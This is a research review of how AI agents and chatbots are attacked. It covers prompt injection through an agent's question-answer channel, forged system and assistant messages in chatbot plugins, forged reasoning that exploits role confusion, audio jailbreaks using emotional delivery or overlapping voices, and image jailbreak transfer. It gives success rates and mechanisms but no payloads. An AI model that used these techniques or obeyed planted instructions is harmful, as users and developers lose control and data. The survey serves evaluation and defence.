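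The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.8% with a full request to 84.0% when it had to ask. This drop is a loss of usefulness and isn't evidence that attacks became more effective.

The near-zero result may not extend to other wording. When the simulated user's reply stated the attacker's goal in more natural language, Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out in 58.3% of scenarios. The model may have recognised the stock payload as an attack, or it may have trusted a user's message more than an answer returned by a tool. ASPI changed the wording and the channel together here, so it can't separate these explanations.

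### When obeying the user counts as a failure

Most of these models have their highest ASR when the instruction is in the user's own message, which Sehwag and colleagues call the "dominant attack vector". But the agent cannot know that the user did not write the instruction. One of the attacker's goals is to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris, which some users want. An agent that books the room at its user's request is acting correctly, even though ASR counts the booking as a successful attack.

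The user-message rate therefore mostly measures whether an agent follows instructions and is capable enough to carry this one out. Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate, 29.8%, but it completed only 45.6% of ordinary tasks, so its low rate doesn't show that it is the safest model on this channel.

The gap between user messages and tool outputs is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 75.7% of the instructions in user messages but only 2.1% of those in tool outputs, so its compliance depended heavily on the channel. DeepSeek V3.2 carried out nearly equal shares, 65.5% and 65.4% respectively. The wording also differed between channels, since the user messages contained the bare goal and the tool outputs contained the stock payload, but such a large difference between the models is hard to attribute to wording.

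ASPI also compares instructions in the user's first message with instructions in the user's reply to the agent's question. The attack success rate was 25.4 percentage points higher in the reply for Qwen3-32B and 20.1 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7. However, Scale AI's documentation shows that the reply condition used three phrasings and counted a scenario as broken if any of them worked, while the first-message condition used a single attempt with different wording. The increases could come from the extra attempts, so they are weak evidence that asking a question makes a model trust its user more.

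An outsider can more realistically plant an instruction in the answer to an agent's question than in the user's first message. In the cases Sehwag and colleagues describe, a user copies the answer from a poisoned document, anyone in a Slack channel can reply to the agent, or software assembles the answer from several places. An agent that follows a planted instruction in one of these cases has failed its user, even though it had good reason to trust the message. The measured rates assume that the attacker has already gotten an instruction into the answer, and how often that happens in practice is unknown.

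### What two defences leave

Sehwag and colleagues adapted two existing defences and tested them on the Gemini models. One scans user messages and tool outputs and removes suspicious passages while trying to keep the rest. The other is a tool filter like the one Sakib and colleagues tested, except that it always leaves the question tool available.

| Model and defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, answer to question | Ordinary tasks completed after asking |
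|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, none | 2.2% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, scanner | 1.5% | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, tool filter | 0.3% | 23.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, none | 1.1% | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, scanner | 0.1% | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, tool filter | 0.0% | 19.3% | 68.8% |

With either defence in place, a tester who checked only tool outputs would find almost no successful attacks. Attacks through answers to the agent's questions still worked between 12.3% and 27.0% of the time. The scanner cut successful attacks on Gemini-3-Flash by about a quarter, but it also cut the model's completed tasks by more than half. Siegel says this is difficult because the needed detail and the planted instruction arrive together, so a filter can easily remove both or neither.

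### Custom GPTs, where the user's message was the safer channel

An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025), seems to reverse ASPI's result. It tested popular custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that developers set up with their own instructions, files and tools. Wu, Wu and Zheng tried to make them break OpenAI's rules by producing a violent image, listing system files or summarising an erotic story.

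The same basic requests were made through three channels, with up to three attempts each. They succeeded in 40.5% of 153 combinations of a GPT and a tool when typed into the chat, in 92.2% when the GPT read them in another application on the user's computer, and in 95.4% when they were in an uploaded file.

Wu and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that the indirect routes far exceed any direct method. They tried 12 more elaborate typed attacks only on the 91 combinations that had resisted the basic request. The best of these, which disguised the request with an encoding, worked on 69 of the 91. A user who tried the basic request and then the encoded one would have succeeded on 131 of the 153 combinations, or about 86%, though with twice as many attempts. The fair comparison is between identical basic requests, where the gap is still more than 50 percentage points.

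The attacker in this study is the user, who tells the GPT to read the file or application and follow the instructions in it. The request has the user's authority wherever the text is stored. By the definitions used here, these attacks are jailbreaks delivered through a file or a tool, and they try to get the GPT to break OpenAI's rules.

That largely explains the contrast with ASPI. In ASPI the model should obey its user and ignore strangers, so it follows more instructions from the user's message than from any other channel. With custom GPTs, the request is forbidden whoever makes it, so knowing who sent it doesn't help. The model must still recognise the request as forbidden when it appears in a file, and Wu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's protections were weaker for text that did not come directly from the user.

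A high ASR through user messages can therefore be harmless in one test and a serious failure in another, so averaging the two results would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers try to teach models whose instructions to follow. The software around a model labels each part of its input with a role: *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the person's messages, *assistant* for the model's earlier replies and *tool* for data from outside. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with proposing in 2024 an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks system messages above user messages and both above tool outputs.

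Training includes conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to prefer responses that follow the higher-priority one. If the developer has limited a chatbot to questions about water bottles and a user asks it to ignore that limit, the preferred response is to decline. If a web page tells an assistant to forward the user's emails, the preferred response is to continue with the user's task.

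If outside data appeared only in training examples of attacks, the model might learn to treat any outside data as hostile. To prevent this, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes harmless outside data in 70% of the training examples that don't involve a conflict with such data.

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for resolving a conflict correctly. *Seeing Through Conflicts* reports that training on one dataset for this purpose, *IH-Challenge* (2026), made GPT-5-mini more robust on several security benchmarks. It also notes that this line of work had covered only conflicts in text, not instructions in images.

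### What happens when the role changes

If models learn to trust some roles more than others, moving an attacker's instruction from one role to another should change how often it succeeds. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that small businesses use to add chatbots to their websites, which together run on more than 10,000 sites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, let the visitor's browser send the whole conversation history and did not check whether it had been altered. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight, from the developer.

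Simply asking chatbots on 300 live sites for their hidden system prompts worked 1% of the time. Forged messages got the chatbots to reveal the prompts 56% of the time in the system role and 55% in the assistant role. The forged messages also contained extra instructions, so this comparison mixes the effect of the role with that of the wording.

A laboratory test gave better evidence about the role itself. Kaya and colleagues put adversarial instructions in each role and ran every combination ten times. The table combines their results for five OpenAI models and three system prompts, so each figure covers 150 runs.

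| Attacker's aim | System role | Assistant role | User role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 58% | 31% | 4% |
| Make a sales chatbot write code | 61% | 25% | 0% |
| Send a malicious link with a notification tool | 43% | 25% | 1% |

Here the user's message is the safest channel, because the attacker is the website's visitor and the model is supposed to put the developer's instructions first. The pattern did not hold for Google's three Gemini models, which misused the notification tool in nearly every run, whichever of the two available roles carried the instructions.

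Kaya and colleagues also planted an instruction in a product review that the chatbot would retrieve, and varied the role in which the plugin passed the review to the model. They kept the review, the attacker's goal and the review's place in the conversation the same. Averaged over 11 models and six set-ups, the attack worked about 9% of the time in the tool role and 32% in the user role. This is close to a direct test of whether a model's trust in an instruction depends on its source, and it shows that the role label alone can more than triple an attack's success rate.

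Seven of the 17 plugins passed retrieved text to the model as part of the system role, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the developer's instructions. Stricter system prompts reduced some attacks but did not remove this weakness. Kaya and colleagues argue that the hierarchy's training assumes the labels are correct. A malicious instruction falsely labeled as a system message is outside the cases the model learned from, and the training would lead the model to obey it.

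### How a model judges who is speaking

Correct labels help, but models also rely on the style of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured this inside several models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They put the same web passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

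They then tested the probe on text whose style and label disagreed. For passages written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, the probe assigned an average probability of 79% to 88% to user text in three models. In one conversation, it classified text written like the model's own reasoning as reasoning 85% of the time, even when the text was labelled as the user's.

Attackers can exploit this by imitating a more trusted role. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests and succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that had almost always refused ordinary jailbreaks. When they rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most.

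Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. In Kaya and colleagues' product-review test, changing only the label had a large effect, which suggests a weaker conclusion. In a small test by Fisher, who runs a one-person research company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ignored a harmless instruction all six times it appeared in a tool output and followed the same text all six times it appeared in a user message. When the tool output imitated the markers of a user message, the instruction worked in up to 83% of trials. The label seems to affect the model's behavior when nothing in the text contradicts it, but a good imitation of a user message can override it.

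In ASPI, the model is sometimes right to disregard a message's label. The answer to the agent's question arrives as tool output, but its content is supposed to come from the user, and the agent can't finish the task if it ignores the answer. The hierarchy helps little when a genuine answer also contains a stranger's instruction, because it assigns one level of trust to the whole message. Siegel recommends treating every answer as potentially untrusted. The agent would then need a way to accept the missing detail while checking any new request that came with it, including requests the user meant to make.

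## Text jailbreaks read aloud to models that take audio

A spoken jailbreak comes from the same user and asks for the same forbidden help as a typed one, so a model has no good reason to treat them differently. In tests, some models respond almost identically to both, while others comply several times as often with one as with the other. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Alignment Curse*, arguing that a typed jailbreak should still work when read aloud if the model represents speech and text in nearly the same way internally.

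### How a model takes in speech

Some voice systems transcribe speech and pass the transcript to an ordinary language model. If the transcription is accurate, a spoken jailbreak reaches the model as the same text a user could have typed, so it works equally well. The speaker's tone cannot affect the answer because the transcript leaves it out.

Newer "omni-models" take in sound directly. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A separate encoder converts short stretches of audio into embeddings of the same length, and one language model processes both. Developers typically train only the encoder first, so that it learns to represent speech in a form the language model can already use, and then train the whole system together.

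This training helps the model understand speech, but it may also carry the model's weaknesses over from text to speech. If a spoken sentence produces nearly the same internal state as its typed version, a jailbreak that works in one form should work in the other. Chen and colleagues call this the "alignment curse", using "alignment" to mean the match between speech and text, not the alignment of the model's values.

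### A limit on the gap between speech and text

Suppose a tester types a set of jailbreaks into a model, then plays it recordings of the same words. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$ be the distributions of internal representations that result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}}\,\|\,P_{\text{text}})=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{\text{audio}}}\left[\log\frac{P_{\text{audio}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right].$$

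The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Chen and colleagues prove that if it is at most δ, then

$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe})-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\big|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

In the proof, the same language model produces the answer in both cases, so a given internal state *z* is equally likely to lead to an unsafe answer whether it came from speech or text. The overall chances of an unsafe answer can therefore differ only because speech and text produce different distributions of states. The difference in these chances is at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of states. This distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, by Pinsker's inequality.

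If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.10, so a set of jailbreaks that works 84% of the time in text must work at least 74% of the time in speech. At δ = 2 the limit reaches 1 and is uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A system that transcribes speech perfectly has a δ of zero.

A small δ is enough for text jailbreaks to carry over to speech. But a large δ doesn't predict that a spoken jailbreak will fail, because a model could represent speech and text very differently and still give unsafe answers to both.

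### Three jailbreak methods on two models

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They used three automated methods to turn each request into a jailbreak. PAP adds persuasive arguments, AutoDAN-Turbo searches for new strategies and stores those that work, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside another task, such as editing code. They then converted the jailbreaks to audio with a speech synthesiser.

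The table covers the two models for which they published estimates of δ for all three methods. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | Method | δ | Largest possible gap | Score, text | Score, audio | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
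| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No useful limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No useful limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No useful limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No useful limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The scores come from a grader called StrongREJECT, which rates how specifically and convincingly each answer gives the forbidden help, so they are not strictly probabilities. A lower average can mean that fewer attacks worked or that the answers were less useful to the attacker. The limit should still apply, because the proof works for any quantity between 0 and 1.

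Both results with a useful limit fall within that limit, but δ poorly predicts how much an attack will lose. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lost almost the same amount, although ReNeLLM's δ was about 15 times as large. On InteractiveOmni, the method with the smallest δ lost the most.

The estimates of δ are also rough. Chen and colleagues compressed each representation to 15 numbers and trained a classifier to tell spoken from typed inputs. Compression can hide differences between speech and text, so PAP's true δ may be higher than 0.02 and the true limit looser than 0.10.

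### Why some jailbreaks get lost in speech

ReNeLLM's prompts often depend on formatting. Brackets, line breaks and indentation carry meaning in code, but a speech synthesiser may skip them or read out their names. The model then receives a loose description of a task instead of code to edit. It may also treat a comment in the code as part of the conversation. Because the spoken and typed prompts no longer mean the same thing, there is little reason to expect the model to form similar representations of them.

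Reading jailbreaks aloud lowered their scores less on more capable models. ReNeLLM's score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and from 0.80 to 0.69 on the audio version of GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models understand audio well enough to recover much of the meaning. If so, a jailbreak that fails in speech today could start working after an upgrade that improves the model's understanding of audio.

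PAP writes ordinary prose, yet its score on InteractiveOmni still fell by more than half, so formatting cannot explain this model's results. The model represented speech and text very differently for all three methods. It rarely refused the spoken jailbreaks. At least 92% of its answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but they were much less harmful than its answers to the written versions. The model may have followed the speech poorly.

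That would be weak protection. Two other attacks, which combine a recording with typed text, scored 0.63 and 0.69 on InteractiveOmni. A tester who tried only typed jailbreaks read aloud would have found scores of 0.35 or less and could easily have concluded that the model was fairly safe with audio.

### Spoken text compared with attacks made for audio

Some audio benchmarks use typed jailbreaks read aloud. Others, such as *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), edit the sound of a spoken request. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack on 12 models, using 246 harmful requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on ten open models, using 100 requests.

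The table gives averages across each study's models. The figures from Chen and colleagues are harm scores, and the rest are the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Study | Plain request, spoken | Best text jailbreak, read aloud | Best attack classed as audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Peng and colleagues | 21.5% | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% |

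Chen and colleagues conclude that text jailbreaks read aloud work as well as dedicated audio attacks, and often better. In the other two studies, the best audio attack worked better than the text jailbreaks read aloud. Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers allowed each attack to do.

The strongest audio attack in *JALMBench*, AdvWave, used a language model to refine the wording of the request over 30 rounds, so its 96.2% success rate is poor evidence of whether sound itself is the weak point. The strongest attack in Feng and colleagues' test tried different languages, accents, emotions, ages and speaking speeds, and counted as a success if any version worked. In *The Alignment Curse*, PAP could try up to 25 versions of a request, compared with ten for an attack that edits the recording and three for one that wraps the request in a short story.

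Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can only speak to the target. They took jailbreaks that had already scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to four other models. PAP averaged 0.71, while two existing audio-only attacks averaged 0.21 and 0.27. This shows that a jailbreak developed on one model can work on another when played as audio. But the comparison exaggerates PAP's advantage, because the audio-only attacks were not preselected for success on another model.

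Harmful requests with no jailbreak added give a cleaner comparison of speech and text. Peng and colleagues found average success rates of 17.0% for typed requests and 21.5% for spoken ones, but the gap varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% for text to 58.9% for speech, while Qwen2-Audio's rose only from 6.9% to 7.3%.

Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni's internal representations separated harmful from harmless requests when they were typed but not when they were spoken. The model understood speech well enough to give harmful answers, but its safety training had not carried over to speech. They recommend designs like GLM-4-Voice, which converts speech into discrete units similar to text tokens and had rates of 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech. But Qwen2-Audio also had no real gap between text and speech, even though its encoder is similar to LLaMA-Omni's,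 so how developers train a model may matter more than which kind of encoder they choose.

### The same words in a panicked voice

Reading a typed jailbreak aloud tests whether its words still work when spoken. Speech can also create weaknesses that no typed test could find. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) kept the words of each harmful request the same and changed only how a speech synthesiser delivered them. They played each of the 95 requests to Qwen2-Audio once in each of six styles.

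| Delivery | Successes out of 95 | ASR per request |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

Typed requests also succeeded 4 times out of 95. A tester who used only text, or only a calm synthetic voice, would have missed a roughly tenfold increase in successful attacks.

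Emotional wording had a much smaller effect than an emotional voice. When Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases but kept the voice flat, 11 of 95 requests succeeded. They compare this with 44 successes for neutral wording in an emotional voice. But 44 is also the total for all six deliveries, so they may be counting six attempts for the voice and only one for the wording. The panicked voice alone is the safer comparison, and its 38 successes still far exceed 11.

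Qian and Li suggest two explanations. The one that fits the results better is that safety training included little distressed, whispered or fast speech. The other is that the model detects distress and responds as if to an emergency. This is consistent with requests about self-harm having the highest success rate, but whispered and fast speech also worked well, and neither necessarily sounds distressed.

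Each style changed several features of the voice at once, so the experiment cannot show whether pitch, speed or something else mattered most. The commanding style also used a different synthetic speaker. A small test with real people gave similar results. Three speakers each recorded 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings succeeded.

The effect was weaker on GPT-4o, where 15 of 95 requests (about 16%) succeeded in at least one of the six styles, compared with about 2% in the neutral voice alone. Part of that increase comes from the extra attempts. Qwen2-Audio is a small model from 2024, so its tenfold increase shouldn't be taken as typical of current products.

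Peng and colleagues also varied the voice, using different accents, genders and speech synthesisers, but found a smaller effect. The attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio stayed between 6.9% and 15.4%. Together, the two studies suggest that a speaker's manner matters more than their identity, although the studies used different requests and judges.

The same change in delivery can also have opposite effects on different models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Faster speech made Gemini-2.5 refuse more of these requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse fewer, so a tester can't assume that a delivery that weakens one model's refusals will weaken another's.

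### Models that refuse more when spoken to

Speech doesn't always make a model easier to attack. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on matched harmful requests in text and audio. The table shows the share of English requests that each model refused or safely redirected. The jailbreaks here are single messages.

| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Jailbreak, typed | Jailbreak, spoken |
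|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning version | 98.6% | 98.4% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 24.3% | 29.4% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 22.5% | 45.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 17.4% | 47.7% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning version | 94.4% | 95.3% | 13.5% | 23.6% |

Six of the seven models refused more jailbreaks when they were spoken than when they were written. The seventh, Kimi-Audio, refused fewer spoken jailbreaks in English, though its Chinese results hardly changed. Gemini-3-Flash refused almost three times as many in audio as in text, which moved it from second-worst to second-best. Of the 21 pairs of models, 7 changed order between text and audio.

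Wang and colleagues observed that models tended to give long, detailed unsafe answers to typed jailbreaks and short refusals to spoken ones. They suspect that models prioritize helpfulness more in text. Poor comprehension is another possible explanation. The benchmark counts a harmless deflection as a refusal, so a model that misunderstands a spoken jailbreak could be scored as having resisted it.

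In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in five languages using recordings of real people, and counted misunderstandings separately. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

Unlike *VoxSafeBench*, Savoldi and colleagues found speech to be the riskiest form of input. Their requests differed in that they included stereotypes as well as dangerous requests. In the speech condition, people spoke the harmful content and typed a short follow-up question. Savoldi and colleagues also counted borderline answers along with clearly unsafe ones. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that, on the same prompts, Phi-4 gave more toxic responses to audio than to text, while Qwen2 did the reverse.

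The same model can be safer with speech than with text on one task and less safe on another, which a single figure for "audio safety" would hide. *VoxSafeBench* also asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords, where the safe response is not to restate them. Gemini-3-Pro refused harmful requests more often when they were spoken, but it disclosed the secret in 77.7% of spoken cases, compared with 23.9% of typed ones.

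### Risks with no typed version

Some audio risks don't depend on the words of the request. When Savoldi and colleagues added recordings of silence or background noise to typed requests, Voxtral's rate of unsafe or borderline responses rose by up to 20 percentage points. The requests stayed the same, so merely adding an audio file seems to have weakened the model's safeguards.

A voice assistant's microphone can also pick up other people, so an attacker might speak in the background while someone uses it. Wang and colleagues tested a similar attack by hiding a spoken harmful request beneath a harmless one. Models gave unsafe answers in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Depending on the model, about half to four-fifths of those answers involved hidden requests that it had handled safely when they were asked alone. Those fractions are based on only 27 to 77 unsafe answers per model, but they show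 that overlapping voices can get past a safeguard that otherwise works.

In other tests, the request was potentially unsafe only because of who was speaking, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 90.0% of the children's voices when asked directly, but took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its answers to such requests. Gemini-3-Pro did so in 39.5% of cases, and in 85.0% when it was told in writing that the speaker was a child. These failures show that a model can be able to detect the relevant cue and produce the safe response, yet still fail to connect the two. They are not jailbreaks, since nobody is trying to trick the model.

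### What a typed test can say about a voice product

A tester first needs to know how the product handles speech. If the product sends the language model only a transcript, a typed test covers most of the risk from the user's words, as long as the test uses transcripts the product produces, including any errors.

Companies may not disclose this, but outsiders can look for signs. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compares how a system acts when given a recording with how it acts when given the transcript. Eleven of 23 systems acted on something beyond the words, but only one of the seven commercial real-time voice agents did. This suggests many voice products rely mainly on the words. However, the test covers situations in which the voice should change the system's decision. A system that ignores the voice in those situations might still be vulnerable to a jailbreak read in a panicked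 voice.

A jailbreak that works when typed will probably also work when read aloud to a model that takes in sound directly. Chen and colleagues tested three jailbreak methods on five models, and in 11 of the 15 combinations, the spoken version kept at least half of the typed version's score. Three of the four exceptions were on InteractiveOmni. Developers who find a jailbreak that works in text should assume that it also works in speech until they have tested it.

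A failed typed jailbreak says much less. The limit on the gap between speech and text also applies to defences. If typed attacks succeed with probability at most ε, spoken versions of the same attacks succeed with probability at most

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

Even when δ is as low as 0.02, spoken attacks could succeed up to 12% of the time on a model where typed attacks succeed 2% of the time. The guarantee is more useful to an attacker whose jailbreak already works 84% of the time than to a defender trying to show that a low success rate stays low when attacks are spoken.

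A modest δ also allows tone of voice to have a large effect. In Qian and Li's experiment, the panicked voice raised the success rate by 36 percentage points over typed text. By the same formula, any δ above about 0.26 allows an increase of that size. Chen and colleagues found that δ could stay below 2 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when they changed the voice's tone and speed, but a δ just below 2 allows almost any change in the success rate.

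Testing a voice product therefore requires playing it audio. Reading known typed jailbreaks aloud is an easy way to start, and repeating them in several deliveries would catch weaknesses like Qwen2-Audio's. Testers should also check that the model understood each request before counting a harmless answer as a refusal. Savoldi and colleagues found documented safety evaluations for only 11 of the 38 speech models they reviewed.

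## Image jailbreaks that fail on other models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found short strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, whose internals the researchers could not see. Attacks on image classifiers also carried over from one model to another, so there was good reason to expect jailbreak images to do the same. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 models that take both images and text. Their jailbreak images worked on every model they attacked directly, but on almost no others.

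### More than 40 models and little transfer

All the models were open, so the researchers could calculate how each pixel affected the chance of a harmful answer and adjust the image accordingly. They wanted a single image that would work alongside any harmful request. For each model they attacked, they found one within about 500 rounds of adjustment, whether or not its language model had received safety training.

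The finished image had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built images against eight models at once. These images worked on all eight and took no more rounds to build than an image for one model. They failed on every model outside the group.

The images transferred only between closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical components and differed only in how much extra data their developers had added. An image built to attack one of them raised the harm score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the model it was built for scored 87.5%. Building an image to attack eight close relatives of another model raised that model's score nearly to the maximum.

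Even this attack failed on one related model. The model started from the same components, but its developers first trained its adapter separately. The adapter converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Schaeffer and colleagues took this failure as a strong hint that the adapter determines whether an image jailbreak transfers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues that reported successful transfer. Niu's group had counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no success rates for the same requests without the attack. When Schaeffer's group gave the target model one of the paper's example requests without an image, the model produced nearly the same harmful answer.

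### Changing the input or changing the representation

A year later, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation. An attack on the input can transfer to other models because they all receive the same input, but an attack on a model's internal representation of that input usually can't, because each model has its own.

They illustrate this with two simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, which is its representation, and computes its output with a list of weights $w$:

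$$f(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x).$$

The second uses a different representation, related to the first by an invertible matrix $Q$, and has weights that compensate for the difference:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w.$$

The two matrices cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde f(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)=f(x).$$

An attacker who changes the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. Suppose the attacker instead adds a change $\delta$ directly to the representation. The outputs then shift by

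$$\Delta_{\text{first}}=w^{\top}\delta,\qquad \Delta_{\text{second}}=w^{\top}Q\,\delta.$$

These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $w^{\top}Q=w^{\top}$. For example, suppose $H=2$ and the first network uses only the first number in its representation. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, the second network uses only the second number, so adding 1 to the first number changes the first network's output but not the second's.

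We can also work out how much of an attack survives if $Q$ is a random rotation. The strongest change of a given size pushes the first representation in the direction of $w$. The share of its effect that reaches the second network is

$$R=\frac{w^{\top}Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A random rotation is equally likely to point $Qw$ in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, which means that $R^2$ averages $1/H$. For large $H$, the average size of $R$ is

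$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Several of the language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Gupta and colleagues used have $H=4{,}096$, which gives about 1.2%. That small effect pushes the second network's output the wrong way half the time. The chance that at least a fraction $t$ of the effect survives, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$. At the same $H$, the chance that at least a tenth survives is below 3 in a billion.

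This example compares two models, whereas Chen and colleagues' limit on the gap between speech and text compares two forms of input to one model. The example is also idealised, because real models never compute exactly the same function and their representations differ by more than a rotation. Some input attacks should therefore fail to transfer, and some representation attacks should succeed.

### Classifiers, soft prompts and text suffixes

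Gupta and colleagues supported the mathematical argument with three experiments. They trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet18 that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel changes that made one copy misclassify an image worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to one copy's internal representation worked on that copy but seldom on the others. Changes at the first layer were a partial exception, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much at that point.

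The next experiment used eight language models and "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly did nothing to others with representations of the same size. Success on the original model varied a lot between runs, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the classifiers. For comparison, the researchers relied on the earlier finding that ordinary text suffixes transfer between language models.

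Their last experiment tested text suffixes on 16 vision-language models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They built each suffix against two models and tried it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix, and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the two used to build the suffix.

This shows that text can transfer between models on which images had failed. But the researchers gave the models no image during the test, so it was close to another test of the underlying language models. The wide range also means that a suffix's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another.

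### When representations line up

If the explanation is right, representation attacks should transfer between models whose representations match. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by training it further on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts built on one version often worked as well on the others.

Representations from different versions of the Llama model had a cosine similarity above 0.9, while those from independently developed models had a cosine similarity below 0.05. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some independent pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on another measure, CKA, which ignores rotations. A pair with high CKA and low cosine similarity is close to the case in the mathematical example, where two models hold much the same information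 in different directions.

The vision-language models gave a similar result. No two models represented the same images alike just after the adapter. When the researchers skipped the image encoder and adapter and optimised the numbers entering the language model, the attack transferred. No user could send such an attack as a picture, but its success supports the idea that differences between adapters stop ordinary jailbreak images from transferring.

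### Models trained on images and text together

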